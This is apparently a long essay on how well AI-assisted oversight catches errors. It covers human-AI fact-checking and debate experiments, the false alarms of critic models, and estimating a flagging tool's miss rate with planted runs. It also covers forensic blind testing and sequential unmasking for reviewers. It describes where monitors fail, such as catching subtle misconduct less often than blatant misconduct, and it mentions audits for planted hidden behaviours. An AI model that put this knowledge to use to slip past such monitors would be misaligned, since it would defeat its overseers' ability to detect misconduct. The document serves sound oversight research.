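What an assistant displays can matter as much as its accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals working alone.

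The researchers then compared ten groups of about 72 people each. Each group saw different parts of the assistant's output or none of it. The table shows results for the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
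| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly below 61.5% |

Search results and quotations helped people when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right, but led people to accept its mistakes despite several on-screen warnings that the information might be misleading. People also deferred to a verdict shown with a confidence score. Neither a verdict alone nor a short debate between two versions of the assistant clearly had this effect, though people may have ignored the debate.

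The best method used the assistant's verdict when the assistant was confident, and otherwise used the majority vote of people who had seen the quotations. It was right 91.3% of the time, more often than the people or the assistant alone. This is good evidence that people can improve on a tool that is usually better than they are.

The silent errors in this arrangement were in sentences that the assistant was confident enough to decide alone, which no person reviewed. The published figures imply that it got about 125 of these sentences wrong, which was about three quarters of the errors that remained.

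The quotations also no longer clearly helped once people from the same pool had become better at the task. Showing these people the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than having no help. A form of assistance that works for new reviewers may need retesting once they have experience.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried to extend these results in 2026 in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini on a set of 1,886 questions on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. Choosing between the person's answer and the AI's according to their confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, barely more than the AI's 68.9%. The experiment was far too small to tell whether that gain was real.

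Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. So people benefited mainly by adopting good suggestions. They tended to fixate on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

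Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger version with 416 people and 3,957 questions, many about the behaviour of AI systems. Some participants saw up to three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model. Others worked through subtasks set out by a Gemini model, usually with its answers already filled in. The table shows how often the most common answer among three people was right.

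| Form of help | Model right: alone | Model right: with help | Model wrong: alone | Model wrong: with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 76% | 84% | 37% | 21% |
| Subtasks | 78% | 89% | 36% | 22% |

Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But people with help corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes. On detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

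The candidates appeared in random order without any ranking, so people were not just following a label that showed which answer the model preferred. On a set of questions about lying, when the model's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. The wrong answer was probably more convincing.

The researchers call their comparisons observational, so differences between the groups other than the help may explain part of the drop. They also sorted questions by whether the model was wrong when it answered alone, and that answer may differ from what a participant saw. The drop is large, though, and appeared with two models and two kinds of help.

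The same experiment gives a good reason to keep people involved. On 12.7% of all questions, people working without help were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. People's mistakes also overlapped less with either model's mistakes than the two models' mistakes overlapped with each other. Always picking whichever source was right, the unaided person or Claude Sonnet, would have given 78% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to make that choice. The methods Shi and colleagues tried did slightly worse on average than using the more accurate source for every question.

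### What debate adds

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of people's mistakes in the older consultancy experiments to advisers obscuring the relevant evidence. Debate could help, since an opponent has a reason to point out what an adviser leaves out. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, people judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy when the advisers could read a text that the judges could not. Results were mixed without such an information gap, and very short debates did not help people with difficult reading questions.

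In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate in which each side had three short turns, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

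Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Other people questioned a single adviser, who was assigned to either the true or the false side. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their confidence increased. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence gave an accuracy of 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it.

This result supports debate, with a stronger model than the earlier experiments used. But the debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so about half of its gain could have come from debate simply making people doubt their false beliefs. The group had roughly 90 people, too few to show that 57.6% accuracy is better than guessing. The final difference between the debate and consultancy groups could also have been due to chance.

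People would have been more accurate if they had asked an AI for the answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that the researchers used as a judge, picked the true statement 85% of the time before reading any debate. Debate could still be useful, because it is meant to help when nobody knows whether to trust the model. But the experiment doesn't show whether debate works better than deferring to a model that is usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had outperformed open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

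Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI is risky. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after the debates, though the drop may have been due to chance.

### Critics that find too much

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is the best-known trained critic. It was trained to point out errors in computer code, and it did better than individual human reviewers. Jain and colleagues note that people working with CriticGPT did not outperform it working alone. However, the teams reported fewer nonexistent errors than the critic did. This matters because a critic that finds more real flaws also tends to report more false ones.

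A false alarm from the critic is also a tool error. If the reviewer accepts it, a right answer becomes a wrong one. Suppose a critic objects to 20% of good work and the reviewer accepts a quarter of those objections. The reviewer will wrongly reject 5% of the good work. If only 4% of all the work is faulty, these wrong rejections lower accuracy by more than catching every fault could raise it.

More recent AI reviewers still have this problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judged correct code to be faulty, and that more detailed instructions could make them worse. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found the same imbalance in reviews of code that describes computer chips, where models rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change. The tests measured the AI reviewers' errors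 and did not include people who had to decide whether to believe the reviews.

Not requiring the critic to object might reduce false objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic does not have to argue for a false position, so it works more like a checker than an advocate. The judges were also AI models, and the method helped only when the critics were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

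### No test of a fault in the middle of a chain

None of these experiments planted a silent fault in the middle of a long chain of steps to see whether people would catch it. Recchia and colleagues controlled how often the model was wrong by choosing the questions, and Carro and colleagues assigned advisers to the false side. The other experiments with people used mistakes the models made on their own. All of them sorted their results by whether the final answer was right, and none traced how a particular wrong step affected the person's judgment.

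Jain and colleagues see this as a limitation of their work. Their assistant had several steps, so it could find accurate quotations and still reach the wrong verdict. People who saw only the quotations would then have had good evidence, even though the researchers counted the assistant as wrong. Showing people quotations did no harm in this experiment, but it might if the quotations were misleading.

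In another part of their experiment, Xu and colleagues came closest to studying a fault in the middle of a chain, though by accident. They had GPT-5-mini break each question into about nine subtasks, answer them, and send the ones it was unsure of to a person. The model then combined all the answers into a conclusion. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on some questions about long documents but was 0% on all three sets of questions about deception.

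The error came from how the model divided up the question. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, it produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People could answer every subtask correctly without considering the AI's behavior, so careful work at the later steps could not repair this silent error. Only about 30 deception questions went through this process, so the exact figure means little.

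Silent tool errors are probably harder to catch than the errors in most of these experiments, where people could see both the original question and the disputed answer. In a long investigation, a reviewer may see only a conclusion reached several steps after the mistake, though the extra steps may also give more chances for something to look inconsistent. Researchers have planted such errors in the work of AI agents, but not to test people overseeing the agents with AI help.

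Such a test would also need to measure separately two error rates that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. If each rate is 10%, and a check carried out incorrectly always lets the error through, people will catch only 81% of errors. An overseer who knows only the final accuracy cannot determine whether to design better checks or train people to use the existing ones.

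## Measuring how often an oversight tool is wrong

To know how far to trust a flagging tool, an overseer needs its sensitivity, the share of bad runs it flags, and its specificity, the share of good runs it leaves unflagged. (In the face-matching experiments, "sensitivity" instead meant a single measure that combined both kinds of error.) The tool's ordinary output shows neither figure, so the overseer has to work them out from runs already known to be good or bad.

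In this example, 100 of the same 10,000 runs are bad. The tool flags 90% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

At first the overseer sees only the bottom row. A team could read all 585 flagged runs and find the 90 bad ones, but they would learn nothing about the ten bad runs that the tool missed.

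### Why a spot check finds so little

The obvious next step is to read a random sample of the unflagged runs. If the overseer reads 500 of the 9,415, each missed run has a 5.3% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the ten is about:

1 − (1 − 500/9,415)^10 = 42%

So the sample will probably contain no bad runs even though the tool has missed ten. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the overseer would have to read about 2,440 runs.

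A clean sample does rule out very bad tools. If the tool had missed 55 bad runs, a sample of 500 would still be clean about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard a clean sample only rules out more than about 55 misses. A tool that caught 90 bad runs and missed 55 would have a sensitivity of 62%. The overseer could therefore read 500 transcripts, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the tool's sensitivity was 62% or 90%.

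### Planting runs with known answers

A seeded test, a case with a known answer placed among the real ones, gets around the scarcity of bad runs. Suppose the overseer plants 300 bad runs and the tool flags 270 of them. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 3.4 percentage points

The overseer can apply this estimated catch rate to the 90 real bad runs found among the flags. If the tool catches 90% of bad runs, there were probably about 90 / 0.9 = 100, so it missed about ten. The margin of error gives a range of about 6 to 14 missed runs. Chance variation among the real runs widens this range somewhat, but it is still far more informative than "up to 55". The estimate assumes that the planted runs are about as hard to catch as the real ones.

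A perfect score also leaves some doubt about the true error rate. A tool with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 tests, so zero errors in 300 tests is compatible with a rate of up to about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without an error.

The effect of a 1% error rate depends on the type of error. Missing 1% of the 100 bad runs would mean missing one run, but wrongly flagging 1% of the 9,900 good runs would produce 99 false flags, about as many as there are bad runs.

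### Correcting a raw count

Some tools produce too many flags for anyone to check. The overseer can still estimate how common misconduct is, because the flags come from two groups, bad runs that the tool caught and good runs that it wrongly flagged. If b is the share of runs that are bad:

flag rate = b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for b gives:

b = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

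In the example, the flag rate is 5.85%, so b is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%. This matches the true rate, while the raw flag rate is almost six times as high. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, along with a margin of error that reflects uncertainty about the grader's error rates.

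That margin can be very wide when misconduct is rare. If the true specificity is 95% but the overseer assumes 94.5%, the corrected count falls from 100 bad runs to 41. Assuming 95.5% raises it to 158, and assuming 94% gives a negative count, which is impossible. Measuring the specificity to within half a point would take about 7,300 runs known to be good. Sensitivity matters much less here, since any value within the 3.4-point margin gives between 96 and 104 bad runs.

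With only 585 flags, it is better to read them all. The correction is more useful when the behaviour is common. If 30% of the runs were bad, the same half-point error in specificity would change the estimate by less than half a point.

### Blind tests in a Houston crime laboratory

Accredited crime laboratories have to test their examiners, but the examiners usually know when they are taking a test. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 study that sent laboratories test samples, some declared as tests and some disguised. The laboratories reported both false positives and false negatives more often on the disguised samples.

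In September 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping invented cases into its analysts' ordinary work. Staff in a separate quality division made up names, addresses and licence numbers, copied the police's packaging, and submitted requests in the names of officers who had agreed. The laboratory also has case managers who stand between the people requesting tests and the analysts, an arrangement that *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* considers a precondition for blind testing.

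By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 blind cases, all satisfactorily. The laboratory does several very different kinds of work, so applying the rule for zero errors to each kind separately is more useful.

| Work | Blind cases completed | Highest error rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 1.0% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 2.8% |
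| Firearms | 25 | 11% |
| Forensic biology, including DNA | 16 | 17% |

The record is strong for blood alcohol, but says little about DNA.

"Satisfactory" also described only the examiner's work. Fingerprint examiners searched a database that held the right person's prints under a false name. If the software left that person off its list of candidates, the laboratory still counted the case as satisfactory, because the examiner had done nothing wrong.

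*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary from the forensic statistics centre CSAFE, describes a laboratory that put 376 prints into 144 blind cases over two years. Examiners made no false identifications, and missed only two matches when the software had offered the right candidate. But the software put the right candidate in its top ten only 41.7% of the time, and examiners reported no match for 41% of the prints although the source was in the database. Testing the examiners alone would have given them a nearly perfect score without revealing that the search was the weak step.

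The firearms results also raise the question of whether to count inconclusive results. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or excluded items from the same gun, but they called 225 of the 558 determinations with a known answer (40.3%) inconclusive. For pairs from different guns, 74% were inconclusive, so examiners ruled out a match only about a quarter of the time.

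Neuman and colleagues do not count inconclusive answers as errors, because a damaged bullet may carry too little information for a firm answer. They also chose difficult cases on purpose, so inconclusive answers may be less common in ordinary work. These points fairly defend the examiners, but a defendant still faces a test that seldom rules out a gun that did not fire the bullet, and a reported error rate of zero would hide this. If an AI grader can answer "unclear", its unclear answers should likewise be reported as a separate figure.

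Analysts recognised 51 of the blind cases from the first three years. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, some fingerprints were "too good", and one examiner thought a gun smelled familiar. The laboratory gave a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly spotted a test and charged a dollar for a wrong guess. This encouraged analysts to look for tests, but the quality division also learned what to fix. Its staff began to fill in the forms more messily, sometimes with the wrong hand.

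The tests also exposed faults in procedures. In one case, an analyst copied only some of the text messages on a phone. In another, two people overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff, while materials cost little except in toxicology. The laboratory kept submitting blind cases in 2025, according to a board packet from the Houston Forensic Science Center (2026).

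### Airport screeners and digital-forensics tools

Airports plant tests on a much larger scale. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real passengers' bags, and records whether the screener notices. Many countries require this, and airports also use the results to find screeners who perform poorly. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that some of the images look unrealistic, because of visual artefacts or because nobody would pack a bag that way. A screener who learns to spot the artefacts could score highly without being any better at finding a real bomb.

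Planting threats can also change how people search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers searching simulated bags missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Regular planting may therefore keep screeners alert. But if an overseer plants cases only during a test week, the human reviewers may do better that week than usual. Adding 300 bad runs to the 10,000 would raise the share of bad runs from 1% to almost 4%.

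A projected image tests only the person at the screen. In 2015, ABC News reported on undercover tests in which American government teams tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints and succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, but the result does not show how many of the items a screener should have seen on an X-ray.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the software that investigators use to copy disks, recover deleted files and extract data from phones. Its testers prepare a device whose contents they know, run the tool and compare its output with those contents. In an early test, published in 2002, they ran a standard copying program called dd on a version of Linux. Disks are divided into small blocks called sectors, and when a disk had an odd number of them, the copy left out the last one because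 of the way that version of Linux read disks.

A thousand tests on disks with an even number of sectors would have found no error, and the rule for zero errors would have put the error rate below 0.3%. The rule applies only if the test cases are drawn at random from the cases the tool will be used on. Software with fixed rules makes the same mistake whenever the triggering condition occurs, so the variety of the test cases matters more than their number. A test with small files would never have set off the timer that cut off the Danish telephone records.

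### When good test scores do not carry over

Face recognition systems can do well on tests but badly in use because the test cases are easier than real ones. *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) reports that the best systems score as high as 99.95% on standard tests. It contrasts this with trials by London's Metropolitan Police, where independent reviewers could confirm only 8 of 42 matches.

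These two figures contradict each other less plainly than they seem to. The flagging tool in the example classifies 95% of all runs correctly, yet only 15% of the runs it flags are bad. Similarly, a very accurate face-recognition system that scans large crowds for a few wanted people could produce mostly false matches. An unconfirmed match may also be correct.

Their argument about the test material is stronger. NIST's face-recognition evaluation relies largely on mugshots, with some less controlled images from webcams at service desks. Neither resembles an image from a street camera in the rain. The evaluation searches up to 12 million faces, while some systems search hundreds of millions. A British test that the police rely on included few people aged 12 to 18 and no younger children.

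In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) measured how poor images affect facial recognition. They generated artificial faces, degraded copies of them by changing the contrast, brightness, blur, pose or resolution, and used an open-source system to search for each copy in a set of 167 faces. As the images got worse, especially through blur and low resolution, the system missed more people who were in the set. False matches were generally most common when images were close to their original quality, probably because a clear image makes both right and wrong faces look more similar to it. Very low contrast or high brightness could also cause many false matches.

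The misses are the silent errors here, because a search that returns nobody looks the same whether the person is absent from the database or the picture was too blurred. The two error rates moved in different directions, so an investigator cannot allow for a bad photograph by taking a few points off the published accuracy. Both rates were higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women. A set of 167 faces is far smaller than a police database, so the sizes of these effects may differ there.

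### Planted runs that are too easy

Overseers of AI systems can easily produce planted runs by telling a model to misbehave, but these runs may be more blatant than real misconduct. Suppose that of 100 real bad runs, 60 are blatant and 40 are subtle, and that the tool catches 90% of the blatant runs and 30% of the subtle ones. It will find 54 + 12 = 66 and miss 34. If all the planted runs were blatant, the overseer will believe that the tool catches 90% of bad runs, estimate the total as 66 / 0.9, or about 73, and conclude that the tool missed about seven.

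As a partial remedy, an overseer could grade the planted runs by difficulty and report a catch rate for each grade. The overseer could also have someone who does not know how the tool works write the test cases from real incidents, as Panthi and Abdelfattah did for their rule-based monitor. A third option is to borrow Houston's gift-card scheme and ask reviewers, or another model, to pick out the planted runs. If they can easily do this, the tool may be responding to the same signs that a run was planted.

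Sometimes a second source of information makes it unnecessary to plant test cases. When METR's investigators tried to trace agents' messages back to their transcripts, they were in effect testing the retrieval step with known answers, and because the cases were real, they could not look artificial.

### When the human labels are wrong

Many teams validate a grader by comparing it with human labels, which may also be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, and reviewers label every run, recognising all the bad ones but wrongly calling 1% of the good ones bad. They will label 199 runs as bad, of which 99 are good. If the grader flags 90 of the bad runs and about 5 of the 99 mislabelled ones, it will seem to catch only 48% of bad runs, when it actually catches 90%.

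Reviewers who overlook the same ten runs as the tool will make the opposite mistake and report that it catches everything. This is especially likely when they can see the tool's answers, which is why Mohl and colleagues' human check of their scanners is hard to interpret.

The answer key in a seeded test can also be wrong. The Houston laboratory once prepared a cocaine sample, and the analyst reported both cocaine and methamphetamine. The analyst was right, because the quality division had contaminated the sample with methamphetamine. When a tool disagrees with the answer key, somebody should recheck the case before counting the disagreement as the tool's error.

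### Published results for AI graders and auditors

Developers often report how frequently a grader agrees with people, but this can be a poor guide when misconduct is rare. The tool in the example is right on 94.95% of runs, while a tool that never flagged anything would be right on about 99%. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) at least ranks the two correctly, at about 0.25 for the tool in the example and 0 for the one that flags nothing. Sensitivity and specificity are much easier to interpret than either measure.

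Many published figures also rest on few cases. The 86% agreement between Kraishan's AI judge and a person comes from 92 trials, so the true figure could be from about 77% to 92%. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares AI and human work on professional tasks. Its automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Because the experts often disagreed, the grader could hardly have scored much higher. The experts were judging quality, though, and people may agree more often about whether an agent opened a forbidden file.

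Anthropic's Bloom, released in December 2025, generates test conversations for a chosen behaviour and has a model score them. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ones. The judge therefore put the transcripts in roughly the same order as people did, but the correlation does not show how many bad transcripts would score below a given cut-off. Bloom also distinguished models with a deliberately planted quirk from an ordinary model for nine of ten quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual check found that the ordinary model behaved in much the same way, so the test had wrongly assumed that the two differed.

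Automated auditors have a harder task, since they must decide what to look for. One of Anthropic's agents found 7 out of 10 planted behaviours, but with only ten cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. In a harder test, another Anthropic agent found the hidden flaw in a deliberately mistrained model in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many parallel investigations. A single clean report from such an agent is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no hidden flaw.

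These results come mainly from the organisations that built the tools, and most concern planted behaviour. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies also review finished research work to see which defects their oversight missed. They expect this to take more effort than any other oversight measure they recommend to companies.

### When an update voids the test

The 90% catch rate may no longer hold once the developer replaces the model behind the tool, and small tests often miss a change. Suppose an update lowers the true catch rate from 90% to 85%, so the tool misses 50% more runs. If the overseer tests each version on a different set of 300 planted runs, they have slightly less than an even chance of finding a statistically clear difference. Testing both versions on the same 300 runs makes a change easier to detect, because the overseer can see which runs the old version caught and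 the new one missed. But reused test cases can end up in a model's training data, and developers may adjust the tool's instructions until it passes those cases. Keeping some cases secret and replacing some each time reduces both risks.

### The proposed American rule on AI evidence

American federal courts have been considering when a party should have to prove that a tool is reliable. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires reliable methods when an expert witness relies on an AI tool. The rule does not clearly apply if a party offers the output without an expert, for example through someone who "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program and does not know how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) includes the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's point that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded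 the defendant was guilty.

A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence. The judiciary opened the draft to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

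In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied, and would ordinarily need an expert to do so. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". Under the draft note, judges should consider whether the tests took place in conditions similar enough to those of the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. A 99.95% score on mugshots would not meet the first of these criteria if the case involved a blurred street image. The burden would fall on the party using the tool, whereas the English presumption in the Horizon cases left the accused to find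 evidence of a fault.

The advisory committee decided not to seek further comment on the revised rule for the time being, and in June the committee above it also took no action. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium with outside experts for October 2026, partly to decide whether a rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

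In an article, Bellin looks to the hearsay rule, which restricts evidence of what someone said outside court. The committee had thought the rule probably would not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. For now, no specific rule in federal court requires an error rate when a witness without expertise repeats what an AI tool reported.

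## Arranging oversight so that errors are caught, traced and withdrawn

An overseer who knows that a scanner misses one bad run in ten still has to find the missed runs and correct any report that relied on the scanner. No single safeguard does all of this. Some keep bad data out, some stop a tool's answer from influencing the people who check it, and some let overseers undo the damage later.

### Checking that the data are complete

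A completeness check looks for missing records before anyone analyses the rest. The overseer needs a list of runs or events from somewhere other than the archive, such as the program that started the runs or the bills for computing time. They pick events from the list at random and look for each one in the archive. If the archive holds a share s of the events, the chance that k randomly chosen events are all there is:

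s^k

If the archive holds 90% of the events, a check of 30 events has about a 4% chance of finding none missing. If it holds 30%, as METR's first set of transcripts roughly did, a check of ten would almost certainly find some missing. The check takes a few hours. METR found its missing transcripts this way, and the Danish police districts caught two incomplete files by counting rows.

Checking the archive against the list of runs won't reveal a gap that both share, as with the calls that one Danish operator left out of its own records. A matching total can also mislead, because 10,000 files may include duplicates. Comparing the identifiers of individual runs is better.

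### Recording a view before seeing the tool's answer

A tool's answer can change what a reviewer sees in the data, even when the data are complete. Sequential unmasking addresses this by having the examiner record an interpretation of the raw evidence before seeing the suspect's sample or the tool's answer.

*Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter, proposed the method for DNA samples, which are often ambiguous. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (Curley, Munro and Dror, 2022) describes a later version, linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first documents the distinctive features of the crime-scene print, then looks at the suspect's print. After that, the examiner may revise the first analysis only within limits and must document every change.

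In the Mayfield case, such a record would have shown that the FBI examiner changed five of seven features after seeing Mayfield's print. Dror notes that the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly because of the inspector general's findings about circular reasoning.

An expanded version covers any information an expert needs. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers laboratories a worksheet, examples and training materials for using the expanded version in casework. For AI transcripts, a reviewer could read the user's instructions and the agent's actions, write down a verdict, and only then see the scanner's output.

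The evidence for the problem is much better than the evidence for this remedy. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In one experiment, fingerprint examiners who had previously judged that two prints matched tended to abandon that decision after hearing that an earlier evaluation had matched the prints by mistake.

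Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the remedy in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*. They gave expert fingerprint examiners and students varying amounts of case information before asking them to compare fingerprints and footwear marks. Hiding the case information, or removing only the irrelevant parts, had no detectable effect.

This result is a good reason not to expect large gains everywhere. But the experiment varied what people knew about the case, while sequential unmasking also controls when they see the sample they are comparing. Bias seems to depend on how ambiguous the evidence is, so the method may help with unclear transcripts and make no difference to clear ones.

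### Whether unmasking discards useful information

In sequential unmasking, the reviewer reaches a first verdict before seeing the tool's answer. The tool has not influenced that verdict, so the two can count as separate evidence. Hiding the answer permanently could make the reviewer's decisions worse, because the answer is evidence, but sequential unmasking only delays it.

If a scanner flags 90% of bad runs and 5% of good ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 18. When 1% of runs are bad, a flagged run therefore has about a 15% chance of being bad. If a reviewer who has not seen the flag calls 80% of bad runs and 20% of good runs bad, a "bad" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4. A run that both call bad then has about a 42% chance of being bad, provided the reviewer's errors are independent of the scanner's. If the reviewer had echoed the flag, the chance would still be about 15%.

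Seeing information too early can also narrow what people look for. Epstein (2021), in *Experts Are Not Immune from Cognitive Biases*, relays Dror's example of a laboratory that learns a dead person had used heroin. The staff may go straight to tests for heroin and similar drugs, skip the standard screening and miss fentanyl. The history is relevant, but the staff should see it after the screening.

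Examiners and reviewers need some information before they assess the evidence. A fingerprint examiner needs to know what surface a print was on, and a reviewer who doesn't know that a user allowed an agent to open a file will wrongly report the agent for opening it.

Software can make an AI agent submit its reading of a document before it sees related measurements. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) had AI agents extract figures from manufacturers' datasheets for electronic components. The agents also had access to measurements from an apparatus containing some of those components. In 80% of runs with a Claude model and all runs with GPT-5.1, the agent called a measurement tool before submitting its reading of the datasheet. The researchers then locked those tools until the agent had submitted an answer, which it could not change afterwards.

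Both models extracted all 25 figures correctly with and without the lock. The lock therefore did not reduce accuracy, but it could not have improved it either, because the scores were already perfect without it.

The main drawback for human reviewers is time. Reading the 585 flagged transcripts before seeing a summary would take 195 hours, at 20 minutes each. The method also fails if reviewers receive only flagged runs, because they then know the scanner's answer before they start. Curley, Munro and Dror mention a possible solution, the evidence line-up, in which an examiner has to pick out the right sample from several wrong ones. An overseer could mix unflagged transcripts into the pile in the same way. If these made up half the pile, the reading would take twice as long, but reviewers would also be checking for runs the scanner had missed.

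### Hiding scores and ranks

If reviewers must see some of the tool's output before they work through the evidence, the overseer can at least hide the parts most likely to influence them. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding face-recognition scores until the examiner has decided. But the order of the candidates, not the scores, influenced the fingerprint examiners who searched ranked lists, so hiding only the scores would probably do little in that case.

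Shuffling the list removes the order, and with it useful information about where to look first. An overseer with time to read 100 of 500 ranked transcripts can keep most of the ranking's benefit by taking the top 100 and shuffling only those. The overseer would still miss a bad run ranked 101st. The experiment with fingerprint examiners did not test shuffling as a remedy, so the benefit of shuffling is still a reasonable guess.

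### Blind verification and second tools

In blind verification, a second examiner judges the same evidence without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. Dror argues that without blinding, whatever caused the first error will cause it again. Blind verification requires a second full examination, and someone has to remove the first examiner's notes and markings.

Blind verification can fail even when nobody tells the verifier the first examiner's conclusion. If a laboratory sends only its matches for verification, every verifier knows that the first examiner found a match. Verifiers therefore need a mixture of matches and non-matches or, in AI oversight, of condemned and cleared runs. Even then, the examiner and the verifier may miss the same subtle cases.

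A second tool of a different kind is cheaper than a second person. For example, a program that lists every file an agent opened can check a language model that looks for forbidden access. Suppose each tool misclassifies 5% of 10,000 runs. If their errors are independent, the tools will disagree on 950 runs. Reading those runs would expose 475 of the first tool's 500 errors. It would miss the other 25 because both tools are wrong on those runs.

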